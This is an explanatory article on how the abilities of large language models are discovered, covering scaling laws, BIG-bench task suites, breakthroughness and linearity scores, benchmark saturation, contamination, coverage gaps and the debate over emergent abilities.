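# How the abilities of large language models are discovered: BIG-bench-style task suites, emergent abilities, and abilities found after release

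## What does it mean to discover what a language model can do?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. One model can translate a letter, summarise a report, write a computer program and answer questions about law, although its developers wrote no separate code for any of these tasks. Developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it, by giving it tasks and checking the results. This testing has become a field of research with its own collections of tests, such as BIG-bench. Researchers disagree most about whether some abilities appear suddenly as models get larger and whether anyone can predict them.

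### How a model acquires abilities that nobody programmed

During training, the network processes a large body of text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the strengths of the network's connections so that the network would give that token a slightly higher probability next time. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, on 300 billion tokens in this way.

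Predicting text can involve other tasks, such as translation and arithmetic. Jason Wei and Rishi Bommasani's Stanford HAI article *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The Swahili translation of 'artificial intelligence' is". A model that continues the sentence correctly has translated the phrase. Likewise, a network can predict the text of an arithmetic book better if part of it does sums. Developers choose the text and the training method, but they do not program the abilities one by one. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) contrast this with ordinary software engineering, where people write the instructions by hand.

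Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59. Nobody gave Claude an algorithm for addition, yet it can find the sum without writing down any steps. Anthropic's researchers traced the computation and found two parallel paths, one that approximates the sum and one that determines its last digit, which together give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Its developers therefore could not have learned the actual method from a design document or from Claude's own explanation. They also could not rely on tracing to find everything else the model does, because by Anthropic's estimate the technique captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work to analyse.

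Much larger abilities can also arise without being planned. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, and that its security skills came from general training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work.

### Parameters, training compute and loss

A model's parameters are its adjustable connection strengths. A formula that estimates the price of a house by multiplying its floor area by one number and adding another has two parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion, and Brown and colleagues trained seven smaller models alongside it, the smallest with 125 million. When models differ mainly in size, as these do, researchers can plot their scores against size to produce a scaling curve.

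Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that a developer spends on training. Brown and colleagues estimate it at six operations per parameter for every token. Two are the multiplication and addition that each parameter takes part in, and about four more go to working out how to adjust the parameters. For GPT-3, this gives 6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. That is about 1,400 times as many as for the smallest model in the family. The estimate leaves out the network's attention operation, which typically adds less than a tenth.

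Cross-entropy loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Suppose a text reads "The cat sat on the mat" and the model has seen everything but the last word. If it gave "mat" a probability of 0.5, the loss on that word is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. A probability of 0.9 would give a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 would give 2.30. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text kept out of training.

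The average behaves with striking regularity. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that it falls along a power law as the model, its training data or its training compute grows, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude, a factor of ten million. In its simplest form the relation is

L(C) = L∞ + a · C^(−α)

where C is compute, L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches, and a and α are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. When they use such a formula, fitted on small models, to predict larger ones, they call it a scaling law. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that α is small in many experiments with language models, so that a great deal of extra compute buys a modest improvement. If α were 0.05, ten times the compute would still leave 89% of the gap between the loss and its floor.

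GPT-3 extended Kaplan and colleagues' trend by another two orders of magnitude with only small deviations. A developer can therefore estimate the loss of an expensive model before training it, though finding the trend can require testing many training settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They could see no law with 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one.

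### Putting a task to a finished model

To learn whether a model can do a particular task, evaluators need more than its average loss. They need a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers, and a metric, the rule that turns the model's outputs into a number. LAMBADA is a benchmark of passages with the last word missing. Its usual metric is accuracy, the share of passages for which the model supplies the right word. GPT-3 scored 76.2% in Brown and colleagues' basic test. Perplexity, another metric for the same passages, uses the model's probabilities directly and is the exponential of the average loss. GPT-3's perplexity was 3.00, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among three equally likely words.

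The evaluator must also convey the task to the model. One common way is few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples in the model's input before the problem. Wei and Tay (2022), in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with film reviews. The input contains a review labeled "positive" or "negative", followed by an unlabeled one, and the model continues the text with the missing label. Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, as many as its input could hold. They compared this with one-shot prompting, which uses one example, and zero-shot prompting, which uses only an instruction. None of the three changes the model's parameters, so any improvement comes from the input.

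Evaluation after training is different from post-training, despite the similar names. Developers first pretrain a base model on a huge body of text. In post-training, they train it further on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. This changes the model's parameters and possibly its abilities. Evaluation measures those abilities without changing the parameters. In practice, as Bengio and colleagues describe, developers alternate between short rounds of training and testing until the model meets their specification. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training can shift a model's scores substantially without adding to its pretraining compute. Researchers who mix base and post-trained models when comparing models by size may therefore attribute to size a difference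 caused by post-training.

### An ability and a score

An ability, or capability, is something a model can do when asked in at least one way, even if no one has asked that way yet. A score records how the model did when asked in one particular way. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a somewhat stricter definition from philosophers, in which a system is capable of a task exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The word "reliably" excludes luck, since a model that guesses at random on four-option questions still gets about a quarter of them right.

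Psychologists and linguists have long made a similar distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, what a person does on a given occasion. Performance can overstate or understate competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes by cheating and a student who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. The paper argues that researchers who study language models worry a good deal about the first kind of error and very little about the second. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions the false-belief test, which checks whether a child grasps that someone else can believe something untrue. A child may fail it merely because she did not understand the question.

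A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task, or that the evaluator posed the task badly. In LAMBADA, the answer is always the single last word of a passage, but nothing in the passage indicates this, so a model that simply continues the text spreads probability over longer continuations that would be just as natural. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put several solved ones before each problem. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. Most of the gain seems to have come from the blanks, since an appendix to the same paper lists 77.8% for a version without them. But the new format did not help every model. It lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20%, and with only one solved example it did worse than the plain version at every size, perhaps because the models need several examples to pick up the pattern. An evaluator who had tried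 only the one-example version would have concluded that the format was useless.

A low score may instead result from the scoring method. Exact string match, a common metric, gives 1 if the output equals the target exactly and 0 otherwise. If the problem is 36 + 59 and the target is "95", then "94", "ninety-five" and "purple" all get 0, though the first is close and the second is correct. The metric also misses improvements that don't change the model's top answer. If one model gives "95" a probability of one in a thousand and a larger one gives it one in three, but both rank another answer first, both score 0. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) warns that probabilities can hold information that a model's answers to direct questions don't reveal. Evaluators can check for this information only if the developer gives them access to the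 probabilities.

High scores need checking too. The most common worry is contamination, the presence of test material in the training data. Of LAMBADA's 5,153 passages, 2,209 shared a run of thirteen words with GPT-3's training text. Brown and colleagues rescored the model on the remaining passages and got 86.0%, almost the same as before, so memorised passages do not explain the result.

Success on a test is therefore stronger evidence than failure. A model that reliably solves uncontaminated problems under a single prompt has the ability, but one that fails under a hundred prompts might still succeed under another. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists among its open questions how to tell whether a model lacks an ability or the test failed to elicit it, and how to prove an ability absent without trying every possible input.

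### Three kinds of surprise

Researchers call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family. Every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%.

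A model that people have already tested, and perhaps dismissed, can also surprise them by succeeding once someone prompts it differently. The best-known example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. On mathematical word problems, these steps can turn a poor score into a good one without any change to the model.

Other abilities are missed because nobody has thought to test for them. Ganguli and colleagues tried using language models as recommendation systems, which engineers normally build with specialised algorithms, and found that larger models performed increasingly well with little preparation. A language model accepts any text as input, so no list of tests can cover everything someone might ask of it.

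These surprises call for different responses. A developer wants to forecast an ability that appears with size before training the larger model. Better prompts help find an ability that depends on the prompt, and a wider search helps find one outside the tests. In practice, these cases are hard to separate. Chain-of-thought prompting helps large models and, in Wei and Tay's results, does nothing for small ones, so the abilities it brings out depend on both size and the prompt. And an ability that seems to have appeared with a larger model may have been in the smaller one all along, under a prompt that nobody tried.

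### The puzzle

Average loss falls predictably with scale, but individual abilities often do not improve predictably. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where the average for a season is easier to forecast than any one day. Three-digit sums, for example, make up so little of the text a model learns to predict that its accuracy on them can jump with almost no change in average loss. Such jumps are hard to forecast because small models all perform about the same on the task, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) observes. On other tasks, performance gets worse as models grow, or gets worse and then recovers. However, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* cites controlled experiments in which accuracy often followed a simple power law in training compute. Lourie and colleagues adopt as a working assumption a 2025 finding that models which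 reach the same loss on the same training data have the same abilities, even when nobody could have predicted what those would be. If that is right, the loss that developers can forecast largely determines what a model will be able to do, but they still have to test the model to find out what that is.

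## How does a BIG-bench-style task suite work, and when does it stop being informative?

A task suite is a large collection of varied tests that researchers run on the same models in the same way. An ordinary benchmark checks for an ability that somebody already had in mind, while a suite lets researchers compare many abilities at once and sometimes find one that nobody was looking for. The best-known example is BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, which people from Google, OpenAI and the wider research community built together. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), it has 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions.

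### From a contributed task to a scaling curve

Anyone could propose a task for BIG-bench. Reviewers judged each proposal against ten criteria, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a book that students wrote for a seminar at LMU Munich. One criterion, justification, required contributors to explain why the ability was important to measure. Human experts also evaluated every task to check that its problems were sound and to provide a human score for comparison.

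For the arithmetic task, for example, the contributor supplied a file of problems with their correct answers, such as "What is 4,372 minus 1,158?" and "3,214". BIG-bench splits the task into subtasks by operation and number of digits, so four-digit subtraction has its own score. Some contributors wrote programs instead of fixed lists of problems.

Each task also has a preferred metric, which researchers use when they want a single score for it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, count 39 preferred metrics across the suite. Three of them account for 93% of the results that Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, took from the BIG-bench repository after some initial filtering. Exact string match suits tasks such as subtraction, where each problem has one right answer. Multiple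 choice grade gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option, and 0 otherwise. ROUGE-L-Sum, used for longer answers, measures how much wording the output shares with a reference text.

Researchers then run the problems on several model families, each made up of models that have much the same design and training data but differ in size. Ye and colleagues had results for GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher, Google's PaLM and three variants of BIG-G, another Google family, whose models range from 2 million to 137 billion parameters. Each prompt contained zero, one, two, three or five solved examples.

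For each subtask, researchers draw a separate scaling curve for each model family and each number of examples in the prompt. Families get separate curves because they differ in much besides size. Ye and colleagues note that scores typically rise a great deal between zero examples and one, and more steadily after that, so the same models can produce quite different curves depending on how many examples they are given.

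The result is a very large table. Ye and colleagues excluded the programs, the subtasks with fewer than 100 problems and those on which every model scored zero, which left 56,143 results for 51 models on 313 subtasks. Testing every model on every subtask with every number of examples would have produced 79,815 results, so about 30% are missing.

### Why breadth was the point

The organisers of BIG-bench thought that existing benchmarks were too narrow. *Multimodal Deep Learning* notes that these benchmarks often targeted abilities that language models were already known to have. Such tests cannot reveal new abilities, though they can track progress on known ones. The benchmarks also quickly stopped being informative. Models passed the human score on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language understanding tasks, in less than 18 months.

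An open call for tasks was a way to address both problems. It brought in tasks from linguistics, child development, mathematics, biology, physics, social bias and software development, as well as tasks in languages other than English. New submissions could keep the suite from becoming outdated. Contributors could also submit very small sets, because few-shot prompting needs no training examples. A specialist with time to write only thirty good problems could therefore take part without organising a large labelling effort.

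Scores on small problem sets are imprecise, however. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, its score on 30 problems has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. On 100 problems the standard error falls to 5 points, which is still enough to hide a modest difference between two models. Ye and colleagues left out subtasks with fewer than 100 problems for this reason, but they lost some of the variety the small sets were meant to provide.

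Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, describe MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) as 57 tests on topics that include mathematics, history and law. Every question is multiple choice with four options, so guessing gives 25%, and researchers usually report the average over all subjects. Having one format and one metric makes MMLU much easier to run and summarise than BIG-bench. But its subjects are ones that people already study and sit exams in, while BIG-bench also includes tasks that appear on no syllabus, such as identifying a film from a string of emoji.

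All 57 subjects also share one format, so a model that cannot handle multiple-choice questions will do badly in every subject, even those it knows. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, saw this happen when they reset part of a small model and retrained it on a mixture containing few MMLU questions. Most of the resulting models scored close to 0%, far below the 25% that guessing would give, because they did not produce valid answers. A researcher who looked only at the average might have concluded that the models knew nothing about the subjects.

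The choice of tasks can change which model appears better. Ye and colleagues tested this by trying to reconstruct BIG-bench results from a small part of the suite. They trained a predictor on the results of other models, gave it a new model family's scores on 24 subtasks, and had it estimate the scores on the rest. In one example, they compared a 2-billion-parameter BIG-G model with GPT-3 Large. On the full suite, GPT-3 Large won 30.4% of the comparisons, BIG-G won 14.3%, and the others were ties. When the 24 subtasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of tasks on which models had trailed the average human rater, the predictor wrongly put BIG-G ahead, by 20.1% to 9.8%. With 24 subtasks that the researchers found by searching for informative combinations, it correctly put GPT-3 Large ahead.

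This is one pair of models, chosen to illustrate the point. But Ye and colleagues also found that they could build good small sets by grouping similar tasks and taking one from near the centre of each group. So a suite does not need hundreds of tasks to rank models well, provided that the tasks differ from each other. A small set is less suited to finding abilities that nobody expected, because a predictor can estimate a missing score only for a task that somebody has already written and tried on other models.

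### Measuring how sudden a jump is

BIG-bench provides two measures that help researchers pick out the interesting scaling curves from thousands without looking at each one. Breakthroughness is high when a model family's scores stay almost level and then jump sharply, while linearity is high when they improve at a steady rate. Schaeffer and colleagues use the same formula for breakthroughness but call it the emergence score.

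To compute either number, list the scores y₁, y₂, … from the smallest model to the largest, and take the difference d between each score and the next. Then find the range I, which is the highest score minus the lowest. The range gets a minus sign if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest one does, so that a family that gets worse with size has a negative result. The formulas, as Zhao and colleagues give them, are

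Breakthroughness = I / √(median of d²)

Linearity = I / √(mean of d²)

The two measures differ only in that breakthroughness uses the median of the squared differences and linearity uses the mean. Suppose five models score 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.60. The range is 0.58. The differences are 0.01, 0.01, −0.01 and 0.57, and their squares are 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.3249. The median square is 0.0001, whose root is 0.01, so breakthroughness is 0.58 / 0.01 = 58. The jump to 0.60 makes the range large but doesn't affect the median. It does raise the mean square to 0.0813, whose root is about 0.285, so linearity is only 0.58 / 0.285, or about 2.

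Now suppose the scores are 0.10, 0.25, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70. Consecutive scores differ by 0.15 and the range is 0.60, so linearity and breakthroughness are both 4. Linearity cannot exceed the number of steps between models, so 4 is the maximum for five models, but breakthroughness has no upper limit.

The lack of a limit causes trouble, as some variations on the first example show.

| Scores, from smallest to largest model | Range | Breakthroughness | Linearity |
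|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.03, 0.60 | 0.58 | 58 | 2.0 |
| 0.10, 0.25, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 | 0.60 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 0.030, 0.031, 0.032, 0.031, 0.600 | 0.57 | 570 | 2.0 |
| 0.250, 0.251, 0.252, 0.251, 0.300 | 0.05 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.03, 0.22, 0.41, 0.60 | 0.58 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

The third row is almost the same curve as the first, but its slightly flatter early stretch alone multiplies breakthroughness by ten. In the fourth row, the largest model improves by only five percentage points, yet breakthroughness is close to that of a family that went from almost nothing to 60%. Breakthroughness describes the shape of a curve and indicates very little about how much the models improved. The last row adds two models of intermediate size to the first example. The scores now rise gradually instead of jumping, and breakthroughness falls from 58 to 4.3, although the original five models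 have not changed. A developer who trains few large models will therefore tend to find more breakthroughs.

A small test set can also inflate breakthroughness. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a test cannot measure accuracy in steps smaller than one divided by the number of problems, which is 5 percentage points for a set of 20. Suppose four small models have true accuracies of 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2%, and a large one gets 60%. A very big test set would show the slow improvement among the small models and give a breakthroughness of about 119. With 20 problems, all four small models would score zero more than a third of the time, making the median difference zero and the breakthroughness infinite.

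Chance can also push breakthroughness down. A model that guesses on four-option questions averages 25%, but its score on 20 questions will commonly be about 10 points higher or lower. These swings make the early differences larger, so a real jump at the end of the curve stands out less. For reasons like this, breakthroughness works best as a filter. Schaeffer and colleagues treat a high value as a suggestion of emergence, and checked their results against curves another researcher had labelled by hand.

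### When the best models reach the ceiling

A task can distinguish between models only while some do better on it than others. In 2022, Wei and colleagues counted dozens of BIG-bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. Such tasks are uninformative for now but may become useful when a stronger model arrives. A task on which the strongest models already get nearly everything right will not become more informative as models improve.

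BIG-Bench Hard became much less informative within a few years. Its creators chose 23 BIG-bench tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater, with up to 250 questions per subtask and 6,511 in all. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that by early 2025 leading models had passed 90% and developers had stopped including the test in their reports on new models. MMLU also reached its ceiling, and the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI cite scores above 90% on it as a reason for creating Humanity's Last Exam. They introduce this set of 2,500 expert-level questions in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

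Scores near the ceiling are hard to interpret because the remaining differences are small. If two models get 95% and 97% on a task with 250 questions, the gap is about as large as the sampling error in the comparison. Mistakes in the answer key also matter more, since a model loses marks for answering those questions correctly.

BIG-Bench Hard had other weaknesses that made high scores easier to get. Eight of the 23 tasks had only two possible answers, and another five had at most five, so guessing alone earned many points. Some questions also had shortcuts. In a task that required the model to name a shape from drawing commands, the answer was "triangle" whenever the commands included exactly three lines, so a model could learn this pattern without working out what the drawing looked like. Most questions were short and took only a few steps of reasoning.

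Kazemi and colleagues, most of them at Google, wanted to build a replacement with the same variety. They wrote or adapted a harder task in a similar area for each of the 23 old ones. The old word-sorting task, for instance, used ordinary alphabetical order. In some questions of the new version, the model must sort words by an alphabet with two letters swapped. In other questions, it must find the mistake in someone else's attempt at sorting. The new test has 200 questions for every task except one, which has 120. Its inputs are on average about six times as long as those in BIG-Bench Hard, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers were about seven times as long.

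To make the questions hard enough, the researchers tested each task on two Google models as they wrote it. One was a general-purpose model and the other was a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. If either scored 70% or more, they changed the task and tested it again. For example, the old Boolean task used expressions such as "(not True) or False". The researchers first made the expressions much longer, but accuracy stayed high. They read the answers and found that the model was turning the whole expression into a line of Python, a programming language in which such expressions are already valid code. They then replaced some of the "True" and "False" terms with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which Python cannot evaluate.

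This procedure produces difficult questions, but the difficulty depends partly on the models used in testing. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that if their model had not used Python, they might have stopped at the longer expressions and left a task that other models could solve easily. Comparisons between the two test models and others may also be unfair, because the researchers made each task harder until both test models scored below 70% on it.

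The first results, from February 2025, were low. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 9.8%, and the best reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting, scored 44.8%. These figures are harmonic means, which pull the overall score towards a model's worst tasks. The researchers add one point to each task score to avoid dividing by zero, so a model that scores 50% on one task and 0% on another gets a harmonic mean of about 2%, compared with an ordinary average of 25%. When every question counts equally, the best score is 23.9% for general-purpose models and 54.2% for reasoning models, while random guessing gets 8.4%.

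The choice of average can change the ranking. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, answered more questions correctly than any of the general-purpose models, but its harmonic mean was 6.8%, lower than two of those models' means. It scored zero on two of the 23 tasks. If it had scored 50% on both, its harmonic mean would have been about 16%.

| Task in BIG-Bench Extra Hard | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 | o3-mini (high) |
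|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects in a long list | 6.5% | 76.5% | 90.0% |
| Finding meeting times from several calendars | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.5% |
| Deduction from the rules of a board game | 41.0% | 75.5% | 53.0% |
| Recognising sarcasm | 38.5% | 28.5% | 24.0% |
| Choosing the funniest cartoon caption | 23.0% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Overall (harmonic mean) | 6.0% | 6.8% | 44.8% |

The individual task scores are more informative than either average. OpenAI's o3-mini scored far higher than GPT-4o on counting, planning and arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 also scored well above GPT-4o on counting and arithmetic, but it solved none of the calendar problems. The general-purpose GPT-4o scored higher than both reasoning models on sarcasm and humour. A suite of only mathematics and programming tasks would have shown a large improvement from GPT-4o to o3-mini, but not o3-mini's weakness on sarcasm and humour.

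Some of the low scores come from models failing to finish an answer, which doesn't show that they couldn't solve the problem. DeepSeek R1 got 6% on a task that involves tracking who is dancing with whom, less than half of what guessing would give. Kazemi and colleagues examined scores like this and found that the models had mostly run on until their output broke down, leaving no final answer to mark. These are real failures, but a longer output limit or a more concise method might have changed the scores. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so their results show how models did when the test was new and don't indicate how current models would do.

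### When the answers get into the training data

BIG-bench's openness gave it variety but also exposed it to contamination, because its tasks and answers are on the public web, where developers collect much of their training text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) disclosed that portions of BIG-bench had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, so OpenAI left the suite out of the model's reported results.

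If a model can solve 30% of the problems without having seen the answers, and has memorised the answers to a fifth of all the problems, contamination will raise its score to about 44%. Contamination can distort a scaling curve even more than a single score. If only the newest and largest model in a comparison has seen the answers, its score will jump above the others, and the curve will look as if an ability had suddenly appeared.

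Developers can search the training data for overlaps with the test problems and rescore the model without the affected problems, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 on LAMBADA. A search for identical wording will miss paraphrases and translations of a problem. Outside researchers usually cannot run this check because they do not have the training data.

Test creators can also keep questions secret. Texas A&M (2026) reports that most of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are hidden so that models cannot memorise the answers. But other researchers cannot check hidden questions for errors or shortcuts, such as the triangles in BIG-Bench Hard, and must trust whoever runs the test. Kazemi and colleagues instead published all of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, with automatic scoring, so that anyone could reproduce the results. Over time, publication makes it vulnerable to the same problem as its predecessor.

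For some tasks, such as adding four-digit numbers, a program can generate new problems for every test, so there is no fixed list to protect. Schaeffer and colleagues generated additional problems to measure the arithmetic ability of GPT-3 models more precisely. Generating new examples is much harder for tasks involving sarcasm or cartoon captions, where people must write or select each one.

### When the tasks miss whole areas

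A suite can be difficult and free of contamination and still mislead because it has no questions about something important. This gap is harder to notice than a ceiling effect. A score of 98% suggests that a task is no longer informative, but a table of results doesn't show which tasks are missing.

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) looks for such gaps by using a model's own internal features as a checklist. The method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active on any piece of text. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as English football or loops in computer code. An automatic procedure gives each feature a short label.

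The researchers then run every question in a benchmark through the model and record how strongly each feature activates, averaged over the tokens so that long questions do not count for more. They add up each feature's activity across the benchmark and divide it by the average for all features. A result of 1 means the benchmark covers the feature's concept to an average degree, and 0.5 means half as much. They count a concept as missing from a group of benchmarks if its average result across the group is almost zero.

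Their main experiment applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and ten benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, ethics and bias, not including BIG-bench. A few concepts, such as English football and the openings of new conversations, received a great deal of coverage. Another 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, were missing from all ten benchmarks. These included an assistant explaining why it needs more information and the classification of products or activities under regulations, both of which could easily matter to people who use a chatbot at work.

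Individual benchmarks had larger gaps, and all but one missed at least 30% of the concepts. Many such gaps don't matter, since a mathematics test has no need to cover football, so Bohacek and colleagues used another language model to pick out missing concepts that seemed to belong. AGI Eval, a benchmark of reasoning, had nothing on "the need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence". In a further analysis, they found that MMLU lacked coverage of the Arab Spring and the Cuban Missile Crisis, despite its history tests. SWE-Bench, a popular test of programming, contained little about compilers or computer security, which is consistent with its source material. It draws on twelve software projects, none of them a compiler or a security tool.

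The same features can show where a model is weak. A single score can hide large differences. Bohacek and colleagues cite a study in which a model that scored 54% overall on the MATH benchmark scored anywhere from 27% to 74% depending on the topic. Their method divides scores much more finely, by concept. For each concept, it averages the model's marks on all questions, giving more weight to those on which that concept's feature was more active. Llama did well on concepts related to code and to expressing eagerness to help, but badly on ones related to politely refusing a request. The benchmarks also had little coverage of some closely related concepts, such as keeping professional boundaries in role-play. Bohacek and colleagues suggest that gaps in ability and gaps in coverage may reinforce each other, because developers have less reason to fix a weakness that no popular test measures.

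The results were stable when the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the questions. Features from a different model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, produced similar themes but not the same list of concepts. Stable results can still be hard to interpret, because a feature can be active on a question about refusals without the question testing whether the model can refuse. A low mark may also mean only that the concept tends to occur in hard questions. And the checklist comes from the model, so it cannot include a concept that the model does not represent. The method can help suite designers fill in gaps around concepts the model already represents, but it is less suited to finding an ability that nobody has a name for.

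### Easy questions and reliability

Hard suites leave out easy questions because test creators replaced them with harder ones as models improved. People assumed that a model capable of graduate-level mathematics could also count the mugs in a photograph. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 544 questions that most people find easy.

The Google researchers collected examples of elementary mistakes that users had posted on social media after the release of new models. They used these to list basic skills, including simple arithmetic, following instructions, and perceiving what is in a picture, and wrote new questions for each skill. One question shows a neon sign, and the model must name the colour of the third letter in each word. Every question in the original pool had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge,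 and getting it wrong had to look absurd. At least one of five current models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. The final exam has 136 groups of four questions (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Each group has one original question and three variations that change details such as the wording or the objects.

On a single try, the five best of the 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly, so by the usual standard the exam was close to its ceiling when it was released. Kelly and colleagues then applied a stricter standard, which required a model to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and the variations within a group. The average for the same five models fell to 85.8%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%.

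Part of this drop follows from arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes mistakes at random will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The stricter standard makes small error rates easier to see, even if it reveals no new kind of defect. Those error rates matter when a model has to perform the same step thousands of times without anyone checking.

It also separates models that otherwise look alike. Kelly and colleagues show detailed results for twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All twelve scored at least 98.5% when one success in several tries was enough, but their scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently. Even the weakest of these models therefore had nearly all of the abilities the exam tests, but didn't show them reliably.

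Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text and symbols. The exact percentages depend on how the researchers chose the questions. They kept only questions that some model had already answered wrong, so the exam does not measure how often models fail at easy questions in general. It does show that a model can pass far harder tests and still make such mistakes, which an evaluator would not discover from a suite of only hard problems.

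## Which abilities did Wei et al. report as emergent?

By 2022, researchers had tested several families of language models on BIG-bench, MMLU and many smaller benchmarks. Wei and colleagues surveyed these results for examples of emergent abilities and trained no new models. Most of their evidence comes from scaling curves for five families: GPT-3, Gopher, PaLM, Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Chinchilla.

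### The definition and its source

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do. They expect scores on its scaling curve to stay close to chance up to some threshold of model scale and then rise well above chance. A researcher with only the flat part of the curve could not predict the rise by extending it.

The idea of emergence comes from physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) argued that scientists who know the laws governing a few particles still cannot work out from them how a large collection will behave, because "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". One of his examples is ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen slips through the base and turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which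 has a similar shape and twice the weight, flips at a tenth of that rate. A sugar molecule with about 40 atoms obeys the same quantum laws but never flips, so it keeps a permanent left- or right-handed form.

Wei and colleagues adapted their general description of emergence from Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who applied Anderson's idea to AI. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), Steinhardt uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in quantity, and "phase transition" only when the change is sharp. For example, the change in uranium is sharp because it sustains a chain reaction only above a certain mass, while labour specialises more gradually as a society grows.

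Wei and colleagues in effect combine the two by requiring a threshold. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of later research, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) report that researchers use Wei et al.'s definition more than any other. But they argue that a sudden jump on a benchmark is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense. To identify that kind of emergence, they would look inside the network for a simpler mechanism that explains the new ability.

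Other researchers use "emergent" more broadly. Stanford CRFM's *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021) discusses a definition under which a behaviour is emergent if designers induced it implicitly rather than building it in. Nearly everything a language model does would qualify, including what the smallest models do.

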